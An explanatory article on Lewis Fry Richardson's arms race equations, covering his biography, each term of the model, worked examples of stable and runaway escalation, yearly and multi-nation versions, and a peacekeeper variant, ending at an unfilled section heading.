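# Richardson's arms race equations as a model of mutual escalation

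## What Richardson's equations say

The Richardson arms race model is a pair of differential equations describing how the armaments of two hostile powers change over time. Each side arms faster the more arms its rival has, and more slowly the more it has itself. A constant term for grievance or goodwill raises or lowers this rate. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and weather forecaster, built the model hoping to understand how wars start. The economist Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in the study of markets. He adds that much of the work on other explanations grew out of a wish to criticise the model.

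### From the ambulance convoy to *Arms and Insecurity*

Richardson came from a Quaker family in Newcastle and took a physics degree at Cambridge. In 1913 he took charge of a Meteorological Office observatory in Scotland, where he worked on forecasting the weather by calculation. He left in 1916 to drive an ambulance in France for the Quaker-run Friends' Ambulance Unit. In his rest periods he computed by hand a six-hour forecast for central Europe. The forecast was badly wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, it predicted a pressure rise of 145 millibars on a day when the pressure hardly changed.

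He was also writing about war. In Nautilus' *Cloudy with a Chance of War*, a friend from the unit remembered him saying "let x be the will to hate". Richardson published the resulting essay, *Mathematical Psychology of War*, at his own expense in 1919 and dedicated it to his ambulance section. Google Arts & Culture puts the edition at 300 copies. As MacTutor's *Richardson, Lewis Fry* summarises it, the essay assumed that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity increases depends on the current activity of the opposing nation. Richardson found the same idea in Thucydides, and Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary in 1914, said much the same after the war. Richardson wrote it as an equation and asked what followed from it.

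Richardson left the subject alone for most of the 1920s and turned to psychology, perhaps because another great war seemed unlikely after the first (Gleditsch 2020, *Lewis Fry Richardson*). He returned to it in the 1930s, and in 1935, while principal of Paisley Technical College, he set out his equations in letters to the scientific journal *Nature*. Time magazine reported them in a week when Japan was threatening China and Italy was mobilising against Abyssinia. He revised the meaning of the variables in another letter in 1938 and published the full theory as a 91-page monograph, *Generalized foreign politics* (1939), shortly before the Second World War. He retired in 1940 to study war full time. He first issued *Arms and Insecurity*, the book that made the equations famous, himself on microfilm in 1947 and 1949. A publisher brought it out in 1960, seven years after his death.

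### Rates of change

A rate of change is an amount of change divided by the time it takes. If a country's yearly defence budget rises from £100 million in January to £103 million in July, its rate of change is £3 million divided by half a year, or £6 million per year. The symbol dx/dt stands for the same division over an interval too short for the rate to change. A car's speedometer shows this kind of rate for distance.

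An equation for dx/dt therefore gives the speed and direction in which the level x is moving at a given moment, not x itself. One finds later levels by adding up the movement. This notation can be unfamiliar even to political scientists. One of them, Dina Zinnes, recalls in Gleditsch's volume that she finished graduate school without ever meeting the symbol dx/dt, and went back to study calculus so that she could follow Richardson's book.

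### The equations, one term at a time

Call the two sides A and B, and their levels of armament x and y. Suppose at first that A does nothing except react to B:

dx/dt = ky

The positive number k is the reaction coefficient, which Richardson called a "defence coefficient". If k is 0.3 per year and B's budget is £80 million, the term raises A's budget by £24 million per year. The unit of k is "per year" because k converts an amount of money into an amount of money per year. It also measures how fast a side catches up. With no other force at work, a side that started from nothing would match a rival's constant budget after 1/k years, here three years and four months. Governments have sometimes adopted explicit reaction rules. Smith cites Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

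Weapons cost money, and taxpayers complain. Richardson represented this with a second term that grows with A's own level:

dx/dt = ky − ax

The fatigue coefficient a is also positive and measured per year. With a at 0.2 and a budget of £100 million, fatigue reduces the budget at a rate of £20 million per year. If fatigue were the only influence, A's budget would halve in about three and a half years.

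The last term is a constant, the grievance g:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Grievance is a push to arm that would exist even if neither side had any weapons. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, tied it to feelings about the treaty situation rather than about arms. It is positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one, where it represents goodwill. It is a rate, measured in £ million per year.

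Side B has an equation of the same shape with its own constants, so the whole model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson's equations are general and can describe any two nations. He supposed that all people shared the same motives and that only the values of the constants differed between nations. The table lists the constants, with invented values for the calculation below.

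| Constant | Name | Sign | Unit | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, l | Reaction coefficient | Positive | Per year | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, b | Fatigue coefficient | Positive | Per year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| g, h | Grievance | Either | £ million per year | 5 | −2 |

When both levels are zero, the first equation reduces to dx/dt = g and the second to dy/dt = h. If the grievances are positive, both sides therefore begin to rearm at once. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's conclusion that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent". If B alone scraps its weapons, its level initially changes at the rate lx + h, so B begins to rearm unless its goodwill outweighs its fear of A.

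Richardson also tried a version in which a government responds to the gap between its rival's level and its own, rather than to the rival's whole level. This replaces ky with K(y − x), so the equation becomes dx/dt = Ky − (K + a)x + g. It has the same form as the original, but the fatigue term is now large enough that the two levels always settle down. Richardson thought that rivalry of this sort had some effect, but he rejected it as an adequate description of how nations interact because arms races do happen.

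The coefficient a can represent something other than fatigue. The first equation can also be written as dx/dt = a(X − x), where X = (ky + g)/a. Here X is the level A wants, given what B has, and a is the rate at which A closes the gap between x and X. Smith lists this interpretation alongside Richardson's fatigue and bureaucratic inertia, and points out that the algebra is identical for all three. Anyone who estimates a from budget figures therefore still has to argue for a particular interpretation.

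### One year by hand

If A's budget is £100 million and B's is £80 million, the constants in the table give A a rate of change of 0.3 × 80 − 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 9, or £9 million per year. B's rate is 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 80 − 2 = 14, or £14 million per year. If both rates hold for a year, A's budget rises to £109 million and B's to £94 million.

The rates change slightly during the year because they depend on both levels, which are themselves changing. Taking many short steps instead of one long one gives about 110.1 for A and 93.9 for B. Starting the second year from the rough figures of 109 and 94 gives A a rate of 11.4 and B a rate of 13.4, so A is rising faster than in the first year and B slightly more slowly. Such a process levels off if the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients, and otherwise runs away. Richardson had used the same step-by-step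 method to try to forecast the weather, with far more variables.

In this example, B is contented (its grievance is negative). It still arms faster than A in both years, purely because it reacts strongly to a well-armed neighbour. An observer in A's capital who saw only B's budget could easily mistake it for evidence of hostile intent. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h in the model) is really defensiveness (k and l).

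### What the levels measure

In the 1935 letter, x was a nation's "preparedness for war". Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", because nations also trade, travel and write letters while they threaten one another.

Richardson needed quantities in the same unit to put figures on the model, so he used money. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets out a version in which x is country A's defence budget minus its exports to country B. A country that spends £60 million on defence and sells £75 million of goods to its rival therefore has a level of −£15 million. This definition gives negative values a meaning, which they lack in the original model because a country can't have a negative quantity of armaments. A country at zero may still be heavily armed, as long as its exports to the rival equal its defence budget.

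Once levels can be negative, the reaction term works in both directions. If B's level is −15 and k is 0.3, the term ky contributes −4.5, and A's level falls in response to B's friendliness. The mechanism that drives two hostile powers to arm can therefore also draw two trading partners closer together. The conflict researcher Anatol Rapoport, who wrote the main part of the encyclopedia entry, describes this second path as leading through total disarmament "and beyond to ever-increasing cooperation". However, subtracting exports from arms spending relies on the strong assumption that a pound of one cancels exactly a pound of the other, and it is hard to see why it should. Richardson used this definition when he compared the model with the European defence budgets of 1909–13.

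Later users have interpreted the equations even more freely. The levels can measure numbers of warships or warheads, the accuracy of missiles, or hostility. They can also measure different things on each side, as in Smith's example of the old contest between castle design and siege technology. The two sides may be countries, alliances, individual decision makers or terrorist groups. Smith regards this flexibility as the reason the model is so widely used, but also as its main weakness, because it leaves unclear which evidence would count against the model.

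### "If they did not stop to think"

Richardson wrote in *Arms and Insecurity* that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He thought tradition and instinct would produce this behavior if left uncontrolled, but he did not regard it as inevitable, because people could make the intellectual and moral effort to control it.

The constants in Richardson's equations are fixed, so current arms levels determine future ones. Neither side looks ahead, weighs options, bluffs or makes an offer. The model includes a rate of arming for each side, but no decision to arm or to attack. The equations give only the two sides' arms levels over time, so the claim that a steep rise ends in war is a separate assumption. As Smith notes, it could in principle end in bankruptcy.

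One of the invented critics Richardson argued with in print objects that the theory has no place for a leader who plans aggression like moves in a chess game. Richardson concedes this, but replies that the leader is less free than he looks, as if springs tied the chessmen to heavy weights beyond the board. In his 1951 letter he argued that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, so it is instructive to treat them as deterministic, provided one remembers that the treatment is "a caricature". This argument is more convincing for public complaints about taxes than for a naval building programme, which a cabinet of a dozen people may approve or reject.

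### The security dilemma and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Political scientists call the predicament behind the reaction terms the security dilemma. Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most analysts start from the premise that states have no authority above them to prevent armed conflict, so each must see to its own safety. But weapons that make one state safer also make its neighbour less safe, whatever their purpose. If the neighbour arms in response, both may end up poorer and no more secure.

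The other standard model of an arms race comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two governments, A and B, either arms or does not. Each would most like to be the only one armed, followed by neither arming, both arming, and being unarmed against an armed rival. Arming is therefore the better choice for A whether or not B arms, and the same is true for B. So both arm, although both would have preferred that neither did.

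Richardson's equations describe how quantities change over time, which the basic Prisoner's Dilemma does not. But they leave out the choices that the Prisoner's Dilemma represents, and this omission matters a great deal once the parties act strategically. Rapoport considered the two approaches complementary. He argued that a game theorist can work out how rational governments would play, but takes their interests as given and cannot explain why these two states became enemies rather than some other pair. Richardson's equations do not explain this either, because they take the grievance terms g and h as given.

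## When mutual reaction settles and when it runs away

Two budgets that follow Richardson's equations level off if ab is greater than kl, which is the stability condition. If kl is greater, both can grow without limit. The grievances g and h are not part of the condition, but they affect where the budgets settle, and in an unstable system they can decide whether the two sides race or disarm.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses two evenly matched powers, each with a fatigue coefficient of 0.5 per year and a grievance of £10 million per year. Both have a reaction coefficient of 0.3 per year in the mild case and 0.6 per year in the strong case.

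### Where neither side changes

At an equilibrium dx/dt and dy/dt are both zero, so:

ax = ky + g

by = lx + h

Multiplying the first line by b gives abx = k(by) + bg. The second line allows us to write lx + h in place of by, which removes y and leaves abx = klx + kh + bg. Collecting the terms in x, and repeating the steps for y, gives:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

In the mild case the top of each fraction is 5 + 3 = 8 and the bottom is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so each side settles at £50 million. At that level reaction adds £15 million a year, grievance adds £10 million and fatigue takes away £25 million. A side with no rival would settle at g/a, or £20 million, so the other £30 million comes from the two sides reacting to each other.

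In the strong case the numerator is 11 and the denominator is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, which puts the equilibrium at −£100 million for each side. Defence budgets can't be negative, so no pair of budgets would leave both powers' spending unchanged.

### Two lines in the plane

We can plot A's budget x on the horizontal axis and B's budget y on the vertical axis, so that each point is a pair of budgets. A's budget stops changing along the straight line x = (ky + g)/a, which is x = 0.6y + 20 in the mild case. To the left of this line, A's budget is below the level at which it would stop changing, so A increases it, and to the right A cuts it. B's line in the mild case is y = 0.6x + 20, and B increases its budget below the line and cuts it above.

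The two mild lines cross at (50, 50). If both budgets start at zero, both sides arm and the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the crossing. If both start at 100, both sides cut and the point moves down and to the left to the same crossing. In the strong case, the lines are x = 1.2y + 20 and y = 1.2x + 20. For positive budgets, these lines spread apart and never meet, and both sides arm in the corridor between them. A point that starts outside the corridor moves into it and stays there.

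In this plot A's line has a slope of a/k and B's has a slope of l/b. With positive grievances, they cross at positive budgets only if a/k is greater than l/b, which is the stability condition again. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, draw the same picture for two parties whose hostility tends to return to a base level. They also say that equal coefficients on the two sides would make the lines parallel. This is a mistake, because the mild case has equal coefficients and its lines cross. As Smith notes, the lines are parallel when ab = kl. With all four coefficients at 0.5, for example, there is no equilibrium, and the two sides' combined budgets grow by £20 million a year for ever.

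Suppose B adds £1 million to its budget for some outside reason. The level at which A would stop then rises by k/a, which is £0.6 million in the mild case. If A raises its budget by that much, B's stopping level rises by another £0.36 million, and A's by £0.22 million after that. Each increase is smaller than the one before, so the budgets settle. In the strong case the increases are £1.2 million, £1.44 million and £1.73 million, and they keep growing. Mutual reaction therefore settles when (k/a) × (l/b) is less than 1.

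### How fast: the two modes

The lines show the direction of movement but not its speed. For that, let u and v be the distances of x and y from their equilibrium values. The grievances cancel, which leaves:

du/dt = kv − au

dv/dt = lu − bv

Now look for combinations in which both distances grow or shrink at one common rate, λ. For these, du/dt = λu and dv/dt = λv, so (λ + a)u = kv and (λ + b)v = lu. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling uv gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or:

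λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

The two solutions are the eigenvalues of the system. Each has a mode, the combination of levels that grows or decays at that rate. The quantity under the root is always positive, so both rates are real and the levels never cycle. The rates add up to −(a + b), so at least one is negative, and they multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both are negative and every disturbance fades. If kl is greater, one rate is positive and its mode grows.

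When the two sides have the same coefficients, the modes are simply the total and the gap:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h

In the mild case, the rates are −0.2 per year for the total and −0.8 for the gap. The total's distance from equilibrium halves every three and a half years, and the gap between the two sides halves in about ten months. In the strong case, the rates are 0.1 and −1.1. The gap closes even faster, but the total's distance from equilibrium doubles about every seven years. The table shows each side's budget if both start from nothing.

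| Years | Mild case, k = l = 0.3 (£ million) | Strong case, k = l = 0.6 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 171.8 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 638.9 |

After one year the two cases differ by £1.4 million, which an observer could easily put down to accounting. In the right-hand column, the budget's distance from the equilibrium at −100 doubles every seven years, so the budget itself grows faster than that, passing 100 after seven years and 300 after fourteen.

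Because the gap closes so quickly, the stronger side may cut its budget at the start of a runaway, so such a cut is poor evidence that the race is ending. Suppose A begins at £80 million and B at £20 million, with strong reactions. A's rate of change is 12 − 40 + 10 = −18, so A is cutting its budget by £18 million per year, while B is adding £48 million per year. Two years later A is at £86 million and B at £80 million, and both budgets keep rising from then on.

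The two invented powers in the previous section's worked example have ab = 0.06 and kl = 0.12. Their arms race also runs away at 0.1 per year, even though one of them feels only goodwill toward the other.

No budget grows for ever. Beckmann and colleagues suggest interpreting runaway growth as a climb towards a level at which the conflict changes in nature, for example when fighting breaks out. Mathematical stability does not guarantee peace, and two powers whose spending has settled at £50 million each may still go to war. Smith distinguishes this kind of stability from strategic stability, a term that itself has many meanings.

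### Grievance, goodwill and the threshold

If both grievances in the mild case double to £20 million per year, the equilibrium doubles to £100 million each, but the rates stay at −0.2 and −0.8. If B's grievance disappears and A's stays at £10 million per year, A settles at £31 million and B at £19 million. B still spends money only because A is armed, and A spends £19 million less than its original £50 million because B's budget is lower. Settling a dispute therefore saves both sides money even if only one had a grievance, but it doesn't make an unstable pair stable.

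If both mild powers feel goodwill instead, with g = h = −10, their equilibrium is −£50 million each, and they disarm from any starting point. The strong case is more interesting. With k = l = 0.6 and g = h = −10, the formula gives (−5 − 6)/(−0.11), an equilibrium of £100 million each. It is positive, but it is unstable, because grievance has no effect on the eigenvalues. The total now obeys:

d(x + y)/dt = 0.1 × (x + y − 200)

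The two powers' combined level of arms falls if it starts below £200 million and rises if it starts above. Two powers at £90 million each start by cutting £1 million a year, cut faster over time, and reach zero after 23 years. Two powers at £110 million each start by adding £1 million a year and reach £200 million each after 23 years. None of these powers has a grievance, but the second pair races because each side's fear of the other's existing weapons outweighs its own goodwill and fatigue.

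When the two sides have equal coefficients, the outcome depends only on their combined budget. If A has £150 million and B has £30 million, the total of £180 million is below the threshold, and both sides eventually disarm. B first arms quickly, at £65 million per year, because A's budget is five times its own. With unequal coefficients, the boundary is still a straight line in the plane of the two budgets, but a pound of one side's budget counts for more than a pound of the other's.

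*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connects the runaway case with Richardson's "tragic moral dilemma" and his suspicion that much apparent aggression is really defensiveness. A runaway is evidence that the reactions are strong relative to fatigue, but not that anyone wanted it.

### What disarmament achieves

Richardson called the state in which both levels and both grievances are zero "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". If the grievances remain, the weapons return at a rate that depends on the coefficients. If the two mild powers, each with its grievance of 10, scrap everything at once, they are halfway back to £50 million after three and a half years. Two strong powers that disarm from £100 million each are back at £100 million after seven years and keep arming, so disarmament only delays their buildup.

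One-sided disarmament does not last either, but it saves both sides money. Suppose both mild powers are at £50 million and B alone goes to zero. B's budget at first rises by £25 million per year, because B still has its grievance and an armed neighbour. A's budget starts to fall by £15 million per year, because A has less to fear. It reaches a low of £38 million a little over two years later, and after five years the two sides are almost level at about £41 million. Both then drift back to £50 million. In total, the two spend £250 million less than if B had not disarmed, and A, which promised nothing, accounts for £94 million of the saving.

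A one-sided cut has a lasting effect when reactions are strong and both sides have goodwill. When the pair spend £110 million each, their total is above the threshold and they are racing. If B then cuts its budget to £80 million, the total drops to £190 million, below the threshold. B soon makes up some of the cut, but A's budget falls by more, and over the following thirty years both disarm completely. A cut of £10 million would have left the total at £210 million and only slowed the race. In practice, neither government knows where the threshold is, and B would at first see its own budget climbing again after the cut.

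All this assumes that A reacts to weakness as it reacts to strength, with the same k and the opposite sign. The equations have no term for a government that sees an unarmed neighbour as an opportunity.

### Rivalry over the gap

Richardson took fear to be the force behind his main equations and rivalry to be a separate motive. For both sides, his rivalry variant reads:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

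dy/dt = L(x − y) − by + h

The fatigue coefficients are now in effect a + K and b + L, so the stability condition becomes (a + K)(b + L) > KL. The left side expands to ab + aL + bK + KL, which exceeds KL for any positive coefficients, so this kind of rivalry can't run away.

This is because only one side can be behind at a time. While A hurries to catch up, B eases off, and if K and L are equal, the two responses cancel out in their combined spending. With K = L = 0.6 and the usual fatigue and grievance, both sides settle at £20 million, the same level each would have reached without a rival. Raising K and L to 6 only makes a gap close faster.

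Richardson rejected the variant because real arms races do run away. He might instead have questioned its assumption that parity satisfies each side. Suppose A wants r times B's level and B wants s times A's, so that the gap terms become K(ry − x) and L(sx − y). Without fatigue, the levels settle if rs is less than 1 and run away if it is greater. If each side insists on a 20 per cent lead, rs is 1.44 and no pair of budgets can satisfy both. If A insists on a 20 per cent lead but B accepts four-fifths of A's level, rs is 0.96 and the levels settle, though slowly.

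In 1967 the political scientist William Caspary objected that stability in Richardson's model should depend on the force ratios the two sides want, not on economic restraint. The objection has force because, with no economic burden, a and b are zero in Richardson's equations, so ab is zero and any reaction, however slight, produces a runaway. Two rich, cautious neighbours would race for ever merely because they could afford to, even if each would be happy with half the other's strength.

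Richardson's condition can accommodate the objection if its coefficients are interpreted differently. Written as (k/a) × (l/b) < 1, it already concerns ratios, provided that k/a stands for the ratio A wants and a for the speed at which A moves towards it. The two readings differ when a country gets richer. On Richardson's reading, its fatigue coefficient falls while its reaction coefficient stays the same, so a settled rivalry may run away. On Caspary's, the country wants the same ratio as before and reaches it sooner. Budget figures from a period of constant wealth could not distinguish the two readings, but figures covering a sharp change in one side's income might.

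Caspary thought costs mattered. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reports that reviewers of the field agreed that Caspary's model was the most elaborate treatment of how economic burdens restrain an arms race. The model is nonlinear, which makes its constants hard to estimate, and the later statistical studies used much cruder cost terms.

In one variant by Beckmann and colleagues, which also removes fatigue from the stability condition, each party responds to how fast the other is escalating instead of to the level the other has reached. If A adds p for each unit of B's growth and B adds q for each unit of A's, both return to their base levels as long as pq is less than 1. Fatigue affects only how fast they return. A restrained party can then make up for an aggressive one. For example, with p = 1.2 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.6. Beckmann and colleagues find this variant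 more plausible than the original model, but it has the awkward consequence that a huge arsenal next door provokes no reaction if it has stopped growing.

### One budget a year

Governments set budgets at intervals, usually once a year, and the figures that researchers use are yearly too. The year-by-year version of the equations adds a whole year's change in one step:

x(next year) = (1 − a)x + ky + g

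y(next year) = (1 − b)y + lx + h

*The Richardson Arms Race Model*, an undergraduate module by Zinnes, Gillespie and Tahim, treats the model in this form and also combines the two equations into one. In the mild case, eliminating B leaves A's budget equal to last year's, minus 0.16 times that of the year before, plus 8. A's budget starts at 0, then rises to 10, 18 and 24.4. Anyone who knew this rule could forecast A's budget without looking at B's, even though B's reactions produced the rule.

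With equal coefficients, the total is again easiest to follow. Each year its distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + k − a, which is 0.8 in the mild case and 1.1 in the strong one. *Discrete Dynamical Systems Homework 3* (Paquin, 2007), a homework sheet for students at Kenyon College, compares the equation for the total with the combined defence spending of the two European alliances, which was £199 million in 1909, £205 million in 1910 and £215 million in 1911. The increases of 6 and 10 give k − a = 0.67 and a constant of −127, with a threshold at £190 million. The sheet explains the constant as inflation, but a large negative number makes better sense as goodwill. The calculation is only an illustration, because two increases will always fit an equation with two unknowns exactly. Testing whether real races follow the equations requires longer series.

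The gap between the two sides is multiplied by 1 − k − a each year. In the mild case the multiplier is 0.2, so the gap shrinks smoothly. In the strong case it is −0.1, so the side that was ahead is behind the next year, by a tenth of its former lead. If k + a is greater than 2, the multiplier is below −1, so the lead switches sides and grows every year.

In the mild case, longer budget periods can make the two budgets swing further and further from equilibrium, even if neither side's feelings about the other change. Suppose both governments set their budgets every three years and make three years' worth of change at once. Per period, a is then 1.5, k is 0.9 and g is 30. The equilibrium is still £50 million, but the gap between the budgets is multiplied by −1.4 each period. If A starts at £55 million and B at £45 million, the next budgets are 43 and 57, then 59.8 and 40.2, then 36.3 and 63.7.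 Under the continuous equations, the same starting budgets come within £1 million of each other after three years.

Each side goes wrong by adjusting for three years based on a single reading. A cuts its arms because it is ahead, B adds arms because it is behind, and neither checks again until B has overtaken A. The same problem occurs in computer simulations of motion. Lawlor's *Stable Simulation* gives the example of an object slowed by air resistance, where each time step removes a fraction of the object's speed proportional to the length of the step. If the step is long enough for the fraction to exceed 1, the simulated object moves backwards, which air resistance never makes a real object do.

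For arms budgets, it is less obvious whether the continuous or the yearly equations are the artificial version. Rattinger discusses the claim that yearly equations suit the subject better because governments make decisions at separate moments, but he puts the issue aside as purely formal. That is true while the coefficients are small, but the three-year example settles in one version and not in the other.

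Hou and Cheng (2012), in *Complete Asymptotic Analysis of a Two-Nation Arms Race Model*, restate the yearly equations with each fatigue coefficient limited to between 0 and 1. Under that limit, any pair that meets the condition ab > kl also settles in the yearly version, because neither multiplier can reach −1. The limit is reasonable because a coefficient of 1.5 per period would have a country with no rival and no grievance cut one and a half times its whole budget. The growing swings in the three-year example therefore reflect the length of the step more than any likely behaviour of governments. Late information differs from infrequent decisions, and delayed reactions need separate equations.

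## More than two parties

Richardson introduced his equations with two powers and then extended them to any number. A government with several rivals reacts to all of them at once, so adding a third power can start a runaway arms race among countries whose arms levels would have stabilized if they had faced each other only in pairs. According to Ward (2020), a political scientist who returned to the many-nation version in *Back to the Future*, most later studies still looked at pairs of countries, or added up NATO and the Warsaw Pact and treated each bloc as one side. Smoker (1965), in *Trade, Defence and the Richardson Theory of Arms Races*, was an early exception and covered seven nations.

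### One equation for each party

Number the parties, and let x₁ be the level of party 1, a₁ its fatigue coefficient and g₁ its grievance. The reaction coefficient now needs two numbers: k₁₂ is how strongly party 1 reacts to party 2. For three parties the equations are:

dx₁/dt = −a₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂ + k₁₃x₃ + g₁

dx₂/dt = k₂₁x₁ − a₂x₂ + k₂₃x₃ + g₂

dx₃/dt = k₃₁x₁ + k₃₂x₂ − a₃x₃ + g₃

The coefficients form a square grid, or matrix:

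| | Party 1's arms | Party 2's arms | Party 3's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reacts | −a₁ | k₁₂ | k₁₃ |
| Party 2 reacts | k₂₁ | −a₂ | k₂₃ |
| Party 3 reacts | k₃₁ | k₃₂ | −a₃ |

For n parties, the coefficients form an n-by-n matrix, with the fatigue coefficients on the diagonal, each with a minus sign, and the reaction coefficients off it. Ten nations need ten fatigue coefficients and ninety reaction coefficients. The matrix has n eigenvalues, whose real parts determine whether the corresponding modes grow or decay. As with two parties, arms levels settle if every mode decays and run away if at least one grows.

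### Stable pairs, unstable trio

Suppose all n parties have the same fatigue coefficient a, the same grievance g, and the same reaction coefficient k towards each of the others. Each party's level then appears in the equations of the n − 1 others. Adding up all the equations gives, for the combined level T:

dT/dt = [(n − 1)k − a]T + ng

The gap between any two parties still closes at the rate k + a, however many others there are. The levels therefore settle only if (n − 1)k is less than a. *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model* (Martins, 2021) derives the same two rates. The table applies the rule to the mild powers from the previous section, with k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and a grievance of £10 million per year.

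| Number of powers | Rate, (n − 1)k − a | Each budget settles at (£ million) | Each budget after ten years, from nothing (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 50 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Never settles | 171.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Never settles | 1,340 |

Military budgets would level off between any two of these powers, but they grow without limit when all three compete. The three budgets follow the same path as those of two powers with a reaction coefficient of 0.6, because two rivals at 0.3 provoke as much arming as one at 0.6.

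In *When Lanchester met Richardson*, a talk on models of combat, MacKay (2018) quotes Richardson's conclusion that three stable pairs may form an unstable triplet, and that three unstable pairs always do. Even one unstable pair makes the triplet unstable if all reactions are positive, because a third party can only add to the arms that the pair already react to.

Three identical parties settle only if fatigue exceeds twice the reaction. Beckmann and colleagues say it is enough for fatigue to exceed reaction, which is the rule for two parties. Their example of a stable trio has a fatigue coefficient of 0.1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.05, which puts it exactly on the boundary, where any grievance makes the levels grow steadily forever.

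Martins concludes that no international system can stay stable with an arbitrary number of actors. He sees this as partial support for the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who held that a world with two great powers is the most stable. But the conclusion depends on k staying the same as the number of rivals grows, and a government's attention and money are limited. If it divides a fixed total reaction K equally among its rivals, then k is K/(n − 1), and the condition becomes K < a for any number of parties. For unequal parties, Martins also assumes that reactions don't fade away as more parties join.

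### Ten nations in 1935

In September 1938 Richardson filled in a matrix of coefficients for ten nations as they stood in 1935. He set the values by judgement, without statistics, after several years of following what British radio and the *Glasgow Herald* reported about the friendships and animosities of nations. He summarised those reports in numbers, "with apologies to all concerned". Ward reprints the matrix with every value multiplied by 30, as Richardson did. Most of the ninety possible reactions are zero, meaning one country ignored the other's arms. The table adds up the reactions for six of the ten countries.

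| Country | Fatigue (× 30) | Sum of its reactions to the other nine (× 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30 | 165 |
| Japan | 30 | 84 |
| Italy | 15 | 72 |
| Britain | 45 | 12 |
| France | 54 | 8 |
| Czechoslovakia | 30 | 3 |

Germany's reaction to Czechoslovakia is 36, but Czechoslovakia's reaction to Germany is only 2. Size may explain part of this, because a small country can't match a large one's arms. The date may explain more, because Richardson chose these values in the month of the Munich crisis, when Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia, and the crisis may have influenced his values for 1935. On their own, the two countries would have reached a stable balance, since the product of their reactions (72) is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients (900).

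The system of all ten parties is unstable. The determinant of its matrix equals the product of the eigenvalues. If all ten modes decayed, this product would be positive, because ten negative numbers have a positive product. Complex eigenvalues, which produce swings, come in pairs whose product is also positive. The determinant is −0.37, so at least one mode grows.

Some eighty years later, Ward ran the ten equations on a computer over a weekend, and he knew of nobody who had done so before. He started from military budgets in a 1935 issue of *The Literary Digest*, a magazine Richardson had used. In his plots, the budgets of France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all grow explosively, even though France has strong fatigue and reacts weakly to other countries. In a runaway arms race, the budget of any country that reacts even slightly to the racing powers eventually grows at the same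 rate as theirs.

Ward points out that these countries' real military spending also grew exponentially before the war. This is weak evidence for the model, because the determinant already guarantees runaway growth and Richardson chose the coefficients knowing how the three years after 1935 had gone. Ward thinks the simulated growth is too explosive, partly because Richardson clearly set the damping effect of high spending too low, at least for peacetime, and partly because each country reacts to so many potential rivals, and even allies. We can't separate these two causes using the simulation, since either stronger damping or weaker reactions would slow the growth.

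Ward also sketches an update for thirteen countries in 2017, in which counts of hostile acts in news reports replace Richardson's judgement. He reckons that spending was almost flat in most of these countries, so each country's fatigue should roughly offset the sum of its reactions. That would put the system close to the boundary between settling and running away. Richardson had expected something similar. MacKay quotes him as writing that the world would mostly be content with "just enough stability". Hostile acts are a doubtful measure of reaction coefficients, though, because a country may shell its neighbour without reacting to the neighbour's military spending.

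### Peacekeepers

In Richardson's matrix no reaction is negative, so more arms in one country never mean fewer in another. Beckmann and colleagues drop this restriction and add a peacekeeper, such as a NATO mission, to a conflict between two rivals. The peacekeeper's involvement rises with the rivals' hostility and reduces it. In their example all three parties have a fatigue coefficient of 0.05 and every reaction has a size of 0.1, but the rivals' reactions to the peacekeeper are negative. If both rivals are at level s and the peacekeeper's involvement is c, then, leaving out the constants:

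ds/dt = 0.05s − 0.1c

dc/dt = 0.2s − 0.05c

Without the peacekeeper, the rivals' hostility would grow without limit at 5 per cent per year (taking the coefficients as yearly). The peacekeeper turns this growth into an endless cycle. High hostility draws the peacekeeper in, its involvement reduces hostility, it withdraws as hostility falls, and hostility climbs again. Suppose each rival also has a grievance of 3.5 per year and a starting hostility of 5, and the peacekeeper's involvement starts at 40. Each rival's hostility then swings between about 4.7 and 15.3, and the peacekeeper's involvement between 32 and 48. A cycle takes 47 years, and involvement peaks nine years after hostility does.

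Two hostile parties can't produce this pattern, because their eigenvalues are always real. If one party reacted negatively, their levels could swing, but the swings would always fade, because the two eigenvalues still add to −(a + b).

The cycle is endless only because the rivals' runaway rate of 0.05 happens to equal the peacekeeper's fatigue coefficient. The swings would slowly fade if the coefficient were 0.06 and grow if it were 0.04. A peacekeeper with little fatigue stays long after hostility has dropped, which pushes the rivals further below their equilibrium and makes the next swing larger. If the coefficient is above 0.4, however, the peacekeeper withdraws too readily to contain the race at all.

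In another of their examples, the rivals would settle without a peacekeeper. Adding one only shortens the time the slowest-decaying disturbance takes to halve, from 2.1 years to 1.7.

### Allies who free-ride

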